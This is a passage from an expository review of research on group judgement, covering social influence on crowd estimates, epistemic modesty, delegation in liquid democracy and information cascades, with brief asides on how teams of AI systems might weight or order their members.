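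Lorenz and colleagues found that when students saw each other's answers, their estimates moved much closer together, but the collective error did not fall significantly. They call this the social influence effect. The true answer also ended up closer to the edge of the range of estimates, and the students became more confident even though the group was no more accurate.

The first of these findings is consistent with the groups being as accurate as before. By the diversity prediction theorem, an identity that Lorenz and colleagues use, the group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. If the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the members must have become more accurate on average. Equal deference in the two-member model has this effect. The members' average error variance falls from 2.5 to 1.25, the expected variance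 between them falls from 1.25 to 0, and the group's error variance remains 1.25. The other two findings are more of a problem for anyone who treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, because after the exchange a narrow range of answers is little indication of how close the group is to the truth.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that social influence could make groups more accurate. They tested groups of 40 people in either a decentralised network, where everyone was linked to four others, or a centralised one, where a randomly chosen person was linked to all 39 others, who were linked only to that person. Participants estimated things like the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of people in a crowd wearing hats. They answered once alone and twice more after seeing the average answer of the people they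 were linked to.

There were thirteen groups of each kind. In the decentralised networks, the error of the group's average fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and it fell in twelve of the thirteen groups. Becker's doctoral thesis on the same experiment, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), adds that individual error fell by 23% and the spread of estimates by 43%. Another 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. Their individual error fell by only 3% and their group averages did not improve, so revising alone cannot explain the gain.

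If everyone in a decentralised network deferred equally, the group's average would stay where it was. The average became more accurate because people with accurate first estimates changed them less. Across both kinds of network, the correlation between a person's initial error and the size of their revision was 0.41. This is partly an artefact, since accurate people tended to start closer to the average they were shown and so had less distance to move. After accounting for that distance, Becker still found a correlation of 0.25. The decentralised groups improved more on questions where this pattern was stronger (a correlation of −0.71 with the change in the group's error).

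Nobody told the participants who was reliable. They all had the same opportunity to defer, but the less accurate ones deferred more. *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* found the same tendency among clinicians making diagnostic assessments.

In the centralised networks, social influence had no reliable effect on average. The group's error fell by 43% when the central person's first estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and rose by 19% when it was on the other side. The two-member formula shows why the central person matters so much. If everyone is equally deferential, the central person's estimate and the average of the other 39 each get a share of one half, so the central person has as much influence as everyone else combined.

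In *Groups Are Often Smarter Without 'Opinion Leaders'*, a Futurity article republished by Government Executive, Centola said that opinion leaders were "more likely to lead the group astray than to improve it". The results in Becker's thesis are weaker, since the centralised groups' average error did not change reliably in either direction. The participant given more influence at the centre was also chosen at random, so the experiment does not show what happens when a group gives that influence to its best member.

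### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The results of the two experiments are more similar than the papers' titles suggest. Lorenz and colleagues mention in a footnote that the group's error fell slightly under social influence, especially when students saw only the average. Becker used earlier data to calibrate a model of the process and concluded that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a real improvement.

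How the experimenters summarised the group's answer also matters. Some students in Zurich gave extremely high estimates, which made the arithmetic mean a poor guide. Switzerland's population density was 184 people per square kilometre, but the arithmetic mean of the first estimates was 2,644. The geometric mean, which extreme values affect much less, was 132. Lorenz and colleagues showed students the arithmetic mean but judged the groups by the geometric mean. On all six questions, the geometric mean of the first estimates was too low and the arithmetic mean was too high. Students who moved towards the arithmetic mean therefore raised the geometric mean towards the truth, and would have raised it too far if they had moved far enough.

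In Becker and colleagues' experiment, the effect of moving towards the mean also depended on the initial estimates. On questions that asked for a count, most guesses were low and a few were very high, so the mean was higher than the median. In 21 of 24 such cases in the decentralised networks, the mean and the truth were on the same side of the median, so moving from the median towards the mean at least started in the right direction. The same was true in only 18 of 35 cases on questions that asked for a percentage.

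Researchers disagree about how much the shape of a network explains a group's accuracy. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, describes centralisation as the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed four experiments with 4,002 people in total and found that network structure alone could not explain the results. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* argues that the distribution of first estimates also matters.

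In the Zurich data, the arithmetic mean of the students' first answers was closer to the truth than an individual student's answer in only 21.3% of cases. Following a randomly chosen student would therefore usually have been better than following the arithmetic mean, although the geometric mean was better than either. When most people err in the same direction, social influence can also make the group's estimate look more reliable than it is. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out that the answers of such a crowd cluster more tightly around the biased one. It proposes using differences between individuals, including how strongly they resist influence, to get a better estimate.

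### When people choose whom to follow

A group can also benefit from unequal influence if its members can find out who is reliable. Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, ran two experiments with about 1,400 people, most of them in groups of twelve. In each of 20 rounds, participants estimated the correlation between two variables from a scatter plot. Some people got clear plots and others got noisy or misleading ones, and none of them knew which kind they had. After ten rounds, the researchers redistributed the plots, so people who had been reliable might no longer be.

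The first experiment compared fixed networks, in which everyone saw the answers of three assigned people, with networks in which participants chose up to three people to follow. Everybody saw how well the others had done. The groups that could choose had 18% less error than the fixed groups over all 20 rounds, and 40% less in the second half of each ten-round period, after they had time to adapt.

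In the second experiment, everyone in a network could choose whom to follow, but groups received different feedback. Groups whose members saw everyone's scores had 16% less error than groups whose members saw only their own. They also followed good performers more consistently. The correlation between a person's performance and their number of followers was 0.62 when people saw everyone's scores, 0.3 when they saw only their own, and 0.2 when they saw none. In simulations, making the feedback noisier gradually removed the group's advantage over people who did not communicate.

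Choosing good people to follow only partly explains the improvement. Participants also held on to their estimates more firmly when these were accurate, as in Becker and colleagues' experiment. Almaatouq and colleagues measured this by the weight people gave their own first estimate, which is 1 − a in the two-member model. The pattern explains how even the best performer could gain from the group, since the most accurate person overall is not the most accurate on every plot and can improve by yielding where someone else is likely to be right.

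The average answer of these adaptive groups had 16% less error than the best individual in comparable groups whose members worked alone. The adaptive groups also outperformed those isolated individuals as a group. To do this, they relied on seeing the correct answers after each round, being able to compare everyone's record, and answering the same kind of question 20 times.

The researchers also tried averaging only the top performers' answers. The average became more accurate as they dropped the weakest members, until about four people were left, then less accurate as they went from four to one. As in the group of ten above, relying only on the best member discards useful judgements from the others.

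### Who would adopt a rule of modesty

The question of who yields also arises in a debate about intellectual modesty. In *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis proposes that on almost every question, people should believe what a suitable group of experts believes, and give their own opinion no more weight than that of any other equally competent person. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against this kind of modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He thinks people can sometimes tell that experts or institutions are wrong, and should then trust their own reasoning.

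Lewis recognises that his rule can go wrong if only some people follow it. In his example, Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, while Beatrice and Charlie each think it is 40% likely. All three are equally competent, so the right compromise is their average, about 53%. But suppose Beatrice has already moved to 60% out of respect for Adam, who has not moved. The average is then 60%, because Adam's opinion counts one and a half times, once as his own and again as half of Beatrice's.

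Lewis suggests that people keep two probabilities for a claim, one for how likely it seems "by my lights" and one for how likely it is after taking everyone else's view into account. They should generally report the first, so that others can combine it with their own, and keep the second for their own use. This separates belief from testimony in much the same way as Worsnip's personal take, and it removes the double counting if everyone reports honestly. It does not help when published opinions are already compromises and nobody can recover the originals.

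The rule's effect on a group also depends on who adopts it. Suppose ten people average their opinions repeatedly, five with an error variance of 1 and five with an error variance of 4. The group's error variance is 0.25 if all ten defer equally. It falls to 0.20 if only the less reliable five defer, and rises to 0.80 if only the more reliable five do.

Lewis recommends the rule especially to the effective altruism and rationalist communities, whose members already take an interest in their own errors. People with unfounded confidence in their own theories have less reason to listen. One of Lewis's main arguments for modesty is that mavericks are wrong more often than right. If he is right, a rule that mavericks ignore would give more influence to the people who deserve it least, unless the modest kept reporting their own judgements. Yudkowsky's book discusses "anxious underconfidence", the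 tendency of capable people to doubt themselves too much. If such people are the most likely to adopt the rule, its effect on the group would be even worse.

Lewis says that if everyone stopped thinking for themselves, nobody would discover anything new and the experts' mistakes would never come to light. He suggests a division of labour between overconfident people who search for new ideas and well-calibrated people who judge them. In his experience, the best contrarians are right more often than chance would predict, but still wrong more often than not. He would therefore become somewhat less confident in a consensus when a good contrarian attacks it, without adopting the contrarian's view.

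## Voters who delegate to experts

A member can also defer before it has considered the question at all, by handing its vote to someone else. In liquid democracy, every decision goes to a referendum, and each voter either votes or delegates the vote to another voter, who can pass it on in turn. If Ann delegates to Ben and Ben delegates to Carla, Carla casts three votes. Germany's Pirate Party adopted a platform for this in 2010. Several decentralised autonomous organisations, online bodies whose members vote with tokens, use it to govern billions of dollars, according to Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*

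Voters usually delegate to people they think are better informed, so less reliable members defer to more reliable ones. But if many voters choose the same delegate, the group's decision depends heavily on one person, as it did in the quiz team that copied its captain. In the Pirate Party, a linguistics professor received so many delegations that *Der Spiegel* said his "vote was like a decree".

### When delegation is safe in a large group

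Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia asked whether a delegation rule can be both safe and useful. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) restates both conditions in terms of a rule's gain, the group's accuracy with delegation minus its accuracy when everyone votes.

- **Do no harm:** for any small number ε, the gain is at least −ε in every sufficiently large group.
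- **Positive gain:** the gain is above zero in at least some cases.

Kahng and co-authors proved that no local rule can meet both conditions. Under a local rule, voters decide by looking only at their neighbours in a social network. The other assumptions favour delegation: the question has a right answer, votes are independent, and voters delegate only to more reliable neighbours. Butterworth and Booth (2023), in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, add that the delegate must be more reliable by some minimum margin.

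Voters cannot see how many others are delegating to the same neighbour, so they cannot tell whether delegating will make the group more accurate. Suppose 1,000 voters are each right 60% of the time and all know the same person, who is right 70% of the time. If they all delegate to that person, the group is right 70% of the time, whereas if they voted independently, the majority would almost always be right. But a voter at 60% with one neighbour at 70% could also be in a group where delegating would help.

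Kahng and co-authors also found that capping the number of votes any delegate can receive can avoid this problem. Their proof needs a cap that grows more slowly than √(log n) for n voters, and even for a million voters √(log n) is less than 4. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) objects that someone would have to monitor and control all the delegations, and argues that delegation can be safe without a cap. The published version of this argument is Berinsky and colleagues.

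In one model, anyone can delegate to anyone, with no social network limiting the choice, and voters' reliabilities are drawn at random. Delegation then does no harm if two things are very likely in a large group: no voter ends up with more than a vanishing share of the votes, and delegation raises the average reliability behind each vote by at least some fixed amount.

A weighted vote is predictable if no voter has too much weight. If nobody holds more than C of the n votes, the share of correct votes has a standard deviation of at most ½√(C/n). With 10,000 voters, this limit is half a percentage point when everyone has one vote, and 5 points when the most any one voter holds is 100. As C/n shrinks towards zero, the share of correct votes converges to its expected value, which delegation has raised.

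Berinsky and colleagues prove that three patterns of delegation meet these requirements:

- Each voter delegates with a fixed probability below 1, to a randomly chosen voter who is more reliable.
- Less reliable voters are more likely to delegate, but they choose the delegate completely at random. Average reliability still rises because the people who keep their votes are better than average.
- Each voter delegates with a fixed probability and can choose anyone, but is more likely to choose someone reliable.

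In all three, some voters keep their votes and the others spread theirs over many delegates. Kahng's example fails because everyone delegates to the same person.

If voters are right more than half the time on average, a large group voting independently is already almost always right, so the "do no harm" guarantee means only that the group will still almost always be right after delegation. The large gains come when delegation raises average reliability from below one half to above it. Mooers and colleagues object that voters who knew they were usually wrong on yes-no questions could vote the other way instead. The proofs also establish little about small groups, such as a team of five AI systems.

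### How much delegation is best

Mooers and colleagues study groups of any size in which everyone knows who the experts are. The experts are equally reliable. The other members' reliabilities vary between 50% and the experts' level, and each member knows only their own. A delegated vote goes to a randomly chosen expert.

They prove that if there are at least two non-experts, some amount of delegation always makes the group more accurate than universal voting. Since everyone wants the group to be right, the most accurate combination of strategies must be an equilibrium: no member could improve the group's chances by changing strategy alone. Universal voting is not an equilibrium, because a member who is barely better than a coin toss would help the group by delegating, so the most accurate combination must include some delegation.

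The theorem depends on some members being close to guessing. With an odd number of voters and one expert who is right 70% of the time, delegation cannot beat universal voting if every other member is right more than about 60% of the time.

Whether a member should delegate to an expert can depend on whether someone else already has. Suppose a group of five has one expert who is right 70% of the time and four non-experts who are each right 60% of the time. If everyone else votes, one member's delegation changes the result only when that member and two of the other three non-experts disagree with the expert. The expert's side then wins 3–2 instead of losing 3–2. It is right in 51% of these cases, so delegating barely helps. If one member has already delegated, a second delegation changes the result only when the three remaining non-experts, including the member deciding whether to delegate,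 all disagree with the expert. The three are right in 59% of these cases, so that member should vote.

In Mooers and colleagues' experiments, the non-experts' reliabilities are spread evenly between 50% and 70%. A group of five then does best when members who are right less than 54.3% of the time delegate. About a fifth of members are below this cutoff. The table extends the calculation to other cutoffs and compares delegating with abstaining, where the member does not vote and nobody else gains a vote. In each row, the least reliable members give up their votes.

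| Share of non-experts who give up their vote | Group accuracy if they delegate | Group accuracy if they abstain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| 21.5% | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 40% | 0.725 | 0.724 |
| 50% | 0.718 | 0.723 |
| 65% | 0.708 | 0.717 |
| All | 0.700 | 0.700 |

Delegation can add at most 1.4 percentage points to the group's accuracy, and it lowers accuracy once slightly more than half of the non-experts delegate. With two delegated votes, the expert holds three of the five votes, so the two members who still vote have no effect.

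Abstention has a slightly lower peak accuracy than delegation, but accuracy suffers less when too many non-experts abstain than when too many delegate. Even if 65% of the non-experts abstain, the group is about as accurate as under universal voting. In a group of fifteen with three experts, however, abstention has the higher peak, at 0.849 compared with 0.843 for delegation and 0.832 for universal voting. But Mooers and colleagues show that in some groups universal voting is more accurate than any equilibrium in which members abstain.

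### How much people delegate

Their first experiment had 300 participants, mostly students, who voted in groups of five or fifteen on which of two boxes contained a prize. Each person received a hint and knew how likely it was to be right. Participants delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as was best for the group, whereas they abstained about as often as they should have. Even people whose hints were at least 65% reliable, close to the experts' 70%, delegated 37% of the time in groups of five and 27% in groups of fifteen. The corresponding abstention rates were 9% and 13%.

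In three of four comparisons, groups were less accurate when members could delegate than when everyone voted, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The two rules usually produced the same decision, so there were few cases in which to compare them. The researchers therefore used the participants' recorded choices to simulate each experiment 100,000 times, and looked only at cases where the two rules' decisions differed.

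Universal voting did better than delegation, by any margin, in roughly two-thirds of the simulated experiments. The paper's introduction instead says that universal voting was right in more than two-thirds of these disputed decisions, but the detailed results show a smaller advantage. In groups of five, the most likely result was that universal voting was right in 54% of disputed decisions and delegation in 46%. The rules disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, so group accuracy differed by about two percentage points.

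The second experiment tested whether exact probabilities had encouraged people to delegate. Its 550 participants saw 300 moving dots for one second and judged whether a small fraction of them, 3% or 5%, were drifting left or right. Nobody knew exactly how reliable anyone was. The experts were the top-scoring fifth of each group on the previous 40 trials. Participants still delegated much more often than they abstained, over twice as often in groups of five. Universal voting did better relative to both alternatives than it had in the first experiment.

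| Experiment | Simulations in which universal voting beat delegation | Simulations in which universal voting beat abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Prize boxes, groups of 5 | 70% | 44% |
| Prize boxes, groups of 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Moving dots, groups of 5 | 87% | 58% |
| Moving dots, groups of 15 | 97% | 69% |
| Moving dots, group of 125 | 95% | 48% |

The experts in the dots experiment were only slightly better than everyone else. On the 5% task they were right 63% of the time, compared with 58% for the others. Under the log-odds weights for independent voters, such an expert should get about 1.6 times the weight of an ordinary member. Participants estimated their own average accuracy well but thought the experts were right 71% of the time, which would justify 2.8 times the weight. People with the same beliefs still delegated more than they abstained, so overrating the experts does not fully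 explain the result.

Mooers and colleagues suspect that people compare themselves with the expert and forget about the other voters. If only the two of them were deciding, delegating to the more reliable person would always be right. People deciding whether to abstain are more likely to consider who will still be voting. The high delegation rate among people with good hints fits this explanation, but the experiments did not test it directly. People may instead understand what others are doing but underestimate how much information the group loses when votes become concentrated.

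### The case for delegation

Defenders of liquid democracy can reply that real voters choose their own delegates and often know them. Berinsky and colleagues ran six experiments with 168 people in existing groups, such as classes and company workshops. Participants learned only the topic of a set of questions, such as identifying the countries of famous landmarks, and then decided whether to answer themselves or delegate to someone in the group. Later they answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could estimate everyone's reliability.

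Participants delegated a little under half the time. The researchers' fitted curve implies that someone who was right 43% of the time would delegate about 60% of the time, while someone who was right 88% of the time would delegate about 36% of the time. More reliable people also received more delegations. The researchers found a harmful concentration of votes in only one of 32 cases, and typically about √n of the n voters controlled half the votes. These results support the researchers' model of how people delegate, but Mooers and colleagues point out that the groups did not answer significantly more questions correctly with delegation than with universal voting.

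Delegation can also reduce accuracy in a group of moderate size, even when votes are spread over many delegates. The group of 125 in the dots experiment had 25 experts, who were right 59% of the time, while the others were right 55.5% of the time. If all the others had delegated and each expert had ended up with 4% of the votes, the group would have been right about 82% of the time, compared with about 92% under universal voting. The experts' judgements were slightly better individually, but 25 of them contain less information than all 125 judgements together.

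Butterworth and Booth defend delegation against a different criticism, from Ioannis Caragiannis and Evi Micha, that people who are usually wrong feel confident in their views and will delegate to others who share them. They reply that most people delegate in advance, out of trust and without an opinion on the issue, and that a public voting record eventually exposes false experts. Extrapolating from the Pirate Party, they expect delegates to cast about 90% of the votes in a mature system. Voters who rely on trust may choose better delegates, but this does not limit how many votes each delegate receives. Butterworth and Booth also rely on limits to voting power, and so concede much of the original worry about concentration.

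### Delegates who fail together

The proofs so far assume that voters' errors are independent. In *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when people delegate and then all see the same public report, which may help some voters and mislead others.

In the first example, the report is equally likely to be good or bad. One voter is always right after a good report and right 40% of the time after a bad one, for an average of 70%. Everyone else is right 60% of the time either way. If they all delegate to the voter with the better average, group accuracy falls from nearly 100% to 70%. This is mainly another case of concentration, since a delegate who was right 70% of the time regardless of the report would cause the same fall. The report makes the failures predictable, because the group is wrong 60% of the time after a bad one.

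Their second example depends on correlation. Half of the voters are steady and are right 60% of the time after either report. The other half are volatile. They are always right after a good report and right 30% of the time after a bad one, so they average 65%. If everyone in a large group votes, the majority is right after a good report and wrong after a bad one, when only 45% of the votes are correct. If each volatile voter instead delegates to a different steady voter, group accuracy rises from about 50% to nearly 100%, even though the steady voters are less reliable on average.

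When group members share a source of error, average scores are not enough for choosing a delegate. Among language models, a system with a slightly lower test score could be the better delegate if it remains reliable where the others tend to get the same questions wrong.

Gilbert and colleagues propose a cautious rule under which voters delegate only to someone who is more reliable than they are after each kind of report. This prevents the loss in the first example but also rules out the useful delegations in the second. A looser version allows delegates who are much better after one kind of report and only slightly worse after the other. This raises average reliability, but the group still needs a separate limit on how much weight any delegate collects. Both rules also require knowing how each voter performs after each kind of report, and the researchers leave open how to learn this.

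### Rules that every member can follow

"Defer to anyone better than you" is sound for a member who wants to make one vote more accurate. In the group of five, however, it sends every vote to the expert, and accuracy falls to 70%, which is worse than if nobody had deferred. (Teams of language models can have the opposite problem and follow an expert too little.)

A uniform policy need not have this effect. The best result for delegation in the table also comes from a uniform policy, in which every non-expert delegates if they are right less than 54.3% of the time. But under this rule, many members vote even though they know the expert is more reliable. The rule's weakness is that the correct cutoff depends on the group. With fifteen members and three experts, it is 53.2%, and it is correct only if the other members use it too.

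Partial abstention avoids some of this dependence. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) considers organisations in which voters hold many votes and may choose to cast only some of them, and finds that this compares well with delegation. If each member of the group of five had 100 votes, the expert could cast all of them, a member at 60% could cast 48, and a member at 54.3% could cast 20. These numbers are proportional to the log-odds weights for independent voters. Members need a common scale, but they do not need to know how reliable the others are or how many are holding votes back.

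Voters need to know their own reliability, and Strnad assumes they know it exactly. In the dots experiment, people's accuracy at best weakly predicted whether they chose to vote. The developers of a team of AI systems could instead weight each system by its score on test questions, though they would have to adjust the weights if the systems tended to make the same mistakes.

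## Answers given one after another

A group with no leader or delegate can still waste most of what its members know if they answer in turn. Abhijit Banerjee and, independently, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how this happens. In an *information cascade*, the earlier answers outweigh a member's own judgement, so the member copies them whatever it thinks, and its answer gives later members no new information.

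Suppose the members answer a yes-no question one at a time. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right, and each member's own judgement is right 70% of the time, independently of the others'. Each member sees all the earlier answers but not the judgements behind them. It gives the answer more likely to be right, given those answers and its own judgement, and follows its own judgement if "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

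1. The first member gives its own judgement.
2. The second does too. If its judgement differs from the first answer, the two cancel out, so it is undecided and follows its own.
3. If the first two answers agree, the third member copies them. Even if it disagrees, there are two judgements against one.
4. The fourth member knows that the third would have copied in any case, so it still has only two earlier judgements to go on. It copies too, as does everyone after it.

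If the first two answers differ, they cancel out and the third member is in the same position as the first.

The first two members are both right with probability 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.09, and split with probability 0.42, in which case the process starts again. If x is the probability that the lasting answer is right, then

x = 0.49 + 0.42x,

so x = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.845. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field, give the general formula as p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), where p is each member's reliability.

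The formula does not depend on group size. On average, a cascade starts after three or four members, and the judgements of later members no longer affect the group's answer. A group of a thousand is therefore right about 84% of the time, hardly more often than a majority vote of five members who judge independently (83.7%). Copying still makes sense for later members because it raises their own accuracy from 70% to 84%.

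The result depends heavily on what undecided members do. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' original model they toss a coin, so a second member who disagrees with the first may side with it by chance and start a cascade based on one judgement. At 70% reliability, the lasting answer is then right only 75% of the time. An earlier version of the survey considers a second member who is very slightly overconfident and so always follows its own judgement. This barely affects that member's own accuracy, because the two answers are equally likely to be right, but it raises the accuracy of the lasting answer to 81%, even if all later undecided members still toss coins.

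A cascade rests on so few judgements that a little new information can overturn it. In one of the original paper's examples, members are 75% reliable and settle on the right answer 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if an average of one extra judgement of the same quality becomes public for every 1,000 members, and to 98% if ten do.

Cascades also depend on coarse answers. If members can report exactly how confident they are, each report usually reveals the member's own judgement, and later members get close to the truth. Banerjee's model is an exception. Its members can choose any number between 0 and 1, but they still copy earlier members because they gain only by choosing exactly the right number.

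### A reliable member in the queue

Suppose the first two members are each right 60% of the time and the third is right 90% of the time. The first two agree on the right answer 36% of the time and on the wrong one 16% of the time. If the third member copies them whenever they agree, its own judgement has no effect on those 52% of questions. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.9 = 79.2%, the same as a majority vote of the three.

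A member that has the others' reliability figures can weight their answers instead. Under the log-odds weights for independent voters, one answer from a member that is right 90% of the time outweighs two from members that are right 60% of the time, so the third member should keep its own answer even when both earlier members disagree with it. The benefit to the group depends on the later members, which are each right 60% of the time in the table below.

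| Third member | Later members | Third member's accuracy | Accuracy of the lasting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time, copies any lead of two | Copy any lead of two | 0.648 | 0.692 |
| Right 90% of the time, copies any lead of two | Copy any lead of two | 0.792 | 0.759 |
| Right 90% of the time, weighs the answers | Copy any lead of two | 0.90 | 0.814 |
| Right 90% of the time, weighs the answers | Weigh the answers | 0.90 | 0.90 |

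In the third row, the strong member's dissent can stop a wrong cascade, but the others count it as only one answer and may outnumber it again. In the last row, everyone copies the strong member, so accuracy stays at 90% however many members follow. A majority vote of 99 members answering independently, each with 60% accuracy, would reach 98%.

An early speaker who is only slightly better than the rest can be worse for the group than one who is slightly less reliable. Suppose everyone after the first member is right 70% of the time and all of them weigh the answers correctly. If the first member is right 71% of the time, the second defers to it, as does everyone else, and the group is right 71% of the time. If the first member is right only 69% of the time, the second keeps its own judgement, and the lasting answer is right 80% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it may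 be best for the least reliable members to speak first. Their later survey notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority. (Speaking order also matters in pairs of language models.)

### Members who do not defer

A few holdouts, members who ignore the earlier answers, can stop a wrong cascade from lasting. Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch modelled groups that include some overconfident "entrepreneurs", who give their own judgement too much weight. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) summarises their results: a wrong cascade can last forever if the entrepreneurs still give the earlier answers some weight, but the group eventually finds the right answer if they ignore those answers completely. Bernardo and Welch's simulations suggested that the best share of holdouts shrinks towards zero as the group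 grows.

The holdouts help because later members can judge whether a cascade is wrong by counting how many holdouts disagree with it. At 70% reliability, 70% of holdouts disagree with a wrong cascade but only 30% disagree with a right one. In the averaging model, by contrast, one holdout could pull everyone to its own answer.

Peres and colleagues prove that the best number of holdouts grows with the logarithm of the group's size. The same pattern appears in a simplified version where each member is right 70% of the time, the first few members hold out by giving their own judgement, and everyone else copies the majority of those answers. The table gives the number of holdouts that leaves the most members with the right answer.

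| Group size | Best number of holdouts | Accuracy of everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | 96.7% |
| 1,000 | 43 | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 67 | 99.97% |

Under this arrangement, the holdouts stay at 70% accuracy while the copiers do much better. In Peres and colleagues' own model, the holdouts are scattered through the queue and nobody knows who they are, so the group needs more of them. For members who are 70% accurate on their own, the formula gives the member in position t about a 24/t chance of being a holdout and about a 7/t chance of being wrong. Nearly all of these errors come from the holdouts.

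These numbers maximise how many members end up right. If only the group's majority vote matters, every member should answer independently. When 100 members who are each right 70% of the time vote independently, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 96.7% when 19 answer independently and 81 copy. Skipper's remedy, in which members vote their own judgement but believe the more reliable answer, avoids having to choose between individual and group accuracy.

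### Members who slightly underrate each other

The group can also benefit if everyone defers slightly less than they should. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023) studies members whose evidence varies in strength and is occasionally almost conclusive. If members judge each other correctly, no wrong cascade lasts forever, because someone eventually has strong enough evidence to contradict the majority. But a wrong cascade can last so long that the expected number of wrong answers in an infinite sequence of members is infinite.

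If every member mildly underrates its peers' evidence, the expected number of wrong answers becomes finite. Each member gives the earlier answers too little weight, so its own answer reveals more of what it knows. This makes each member slightly less accurate than it would be if it weighed the same earlier answers correctly, but later members gain from the extra information.

The probability that a member's own evidence puts the chance of "yes" below some small number q is roughly proportional to q^α, so a higher α makes very strong evidence rarer. Underrating is "mild", and helps, if members overestimate α by less than 1. An error within that limit can still be quite large. If the true α is 1, about one member in 100 has evidence that puts the chance of "yes" below 1%, but members who believe α is 1.5 would expect roughly one in 1,000. If members overestimate α by 1 or more, the group never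 settles on an answer. If they underestimate it, they overrate each other, and a wrong answer can last forever.

Arieli and colleagues assume that all members make the same mistake about each other. Their theorem applies to an infinitely long queue and does not give the size of the gain for a group of ten or a hundred.

### Why members defer too much

In all these models, the best policy for a member differs from the best policy for the group. When a member with 70% accuracy disagrees with the first two answers, it will be right 70% of the time if it copies them and 30% of the time if it keeps its own answer, so any benefit from keeping its own answer goes to other members.

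An unpublished simulation described in an online forum discussion shows the same conflict for numerical estimates. Members of a crowd take turns guessing a cow's weight. Each guess is a weighted average of the crowd's average so far and the member's own observation. Every member gives the crowd's average the same weight, D, and their own observation a weight of 1 − D. The crowd's average approaches the truth more slowly when D is higher. Yet until D reached about 78%, a member who repeated the average did better than one who followed the group's rule. Above that level, members did better by giving their own observation some weight.

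The model's equations show where the threshold comes from. Let V be the error variance of the crowd's average, with the variance of a single observation set at 1. Repeating the average gives an error variance of V, while following the rule gives D²V + (1 − D)². Repeating it is therefore better if

V < (1 − D) / (1 + D).

At D = 0.78, the right-hand side is 0.124, so repeating the average is the better choice once the average is as informative as about eight independent observations. If the first member reports its own observation, the average reaches that point after about 185 guesses. At D = 0.5 it takes five guesses, and at D = 0.9 almost four million. The threshold of 78% therefore depends on the length of the queue. In a long enough queue, full deference is the better choice for late members at any D below 100%.

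Deference makes the crowd's average improve much more slowly as guesses are added. Halving its typical error takes four times as many guesses if nobody defers, and about 23 times as many at D = 0.78.

The simulation assumes that observations are free, unbiased and equally reliable, that their errors are independent, and that all members follow the same rule. It also scores every guess, including the early ones. The level of deference that is best for individual accuracy falls from 78% to about 65% when the simulation penalises squared errors, and to about 45% when members see only a noisy version of the average.

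Better incentives may not remove the conflict. In *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) study a planner who decides what each member hears about earlier answers and can pay members to choose a particular answer. Their model uses the same kind of evidence as Arieli and colleagues' model, but its members judge each other correctly. If the expected number of mistakes is infinite without the planner, the planner cannot make it finite by choosing what to disclose. Members ignore their own evidence when they get precise information about earlier answers, and they make more mistakes when that information is vague.

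Payments for disagreeing with the majority can work, but only if the planner can make substantial offers without limit, though the amount paid out can be very small. A planner who could dictate the rule each member follows would need no payments. Developers who set the deference policy of a team of AI systems are closer to having that control than anyone organising a group of people.

### Experiments with people

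People form cascades, though less readily than the theory predicts. Anderson and Holt (1997) showed each participant one private draw from one of two urns, then had them guess in turn which urn was being used. A cascade formed in most rounds where the early guesses favoured one urn strongly enough to make copying rational. *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) reports a related experiment in which the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than rational updating did.

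Arieli and colleagues cite Georg Weizsäcker's meta-analysis of 13 such experiments, in which people gave others' choices less weight than would have earned them the most money. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites later work that found this only when people's own information conflicted with what others did. Participants in Mooers and colleagues' voting experiments instead delegated too much.

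Frey and van de Rijt tested how seeing earlier answers affects majority decisions in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2020). In their laboratory experiment, groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as art, history and geometry (also described in EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, 2020). Some groups could see how often earlier participants had chosen each option, while others answered independently. Seeing earlier answers made individuals more accurate but majorities less accurate. On the 25 questions that most people got right when answering alone, majorities were right in 160 of 200 cases with earlier answers visible and in 179 of 200 without them.

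That comparison favours the independent groups, because the researchers selected the questions by how well people had done alone. On the other five questions, the figures in Frey and van de Rijt's appendix correspond to 23 correct majorities out of 40 with earlier answers visible and 14 out of 40 without. Over all 30 questions, the totals are 183 out of 240 with earlier answers visible and 193 out of 240 without, so the independent groups' advantage is about 4 percentage points instead of 9.5.

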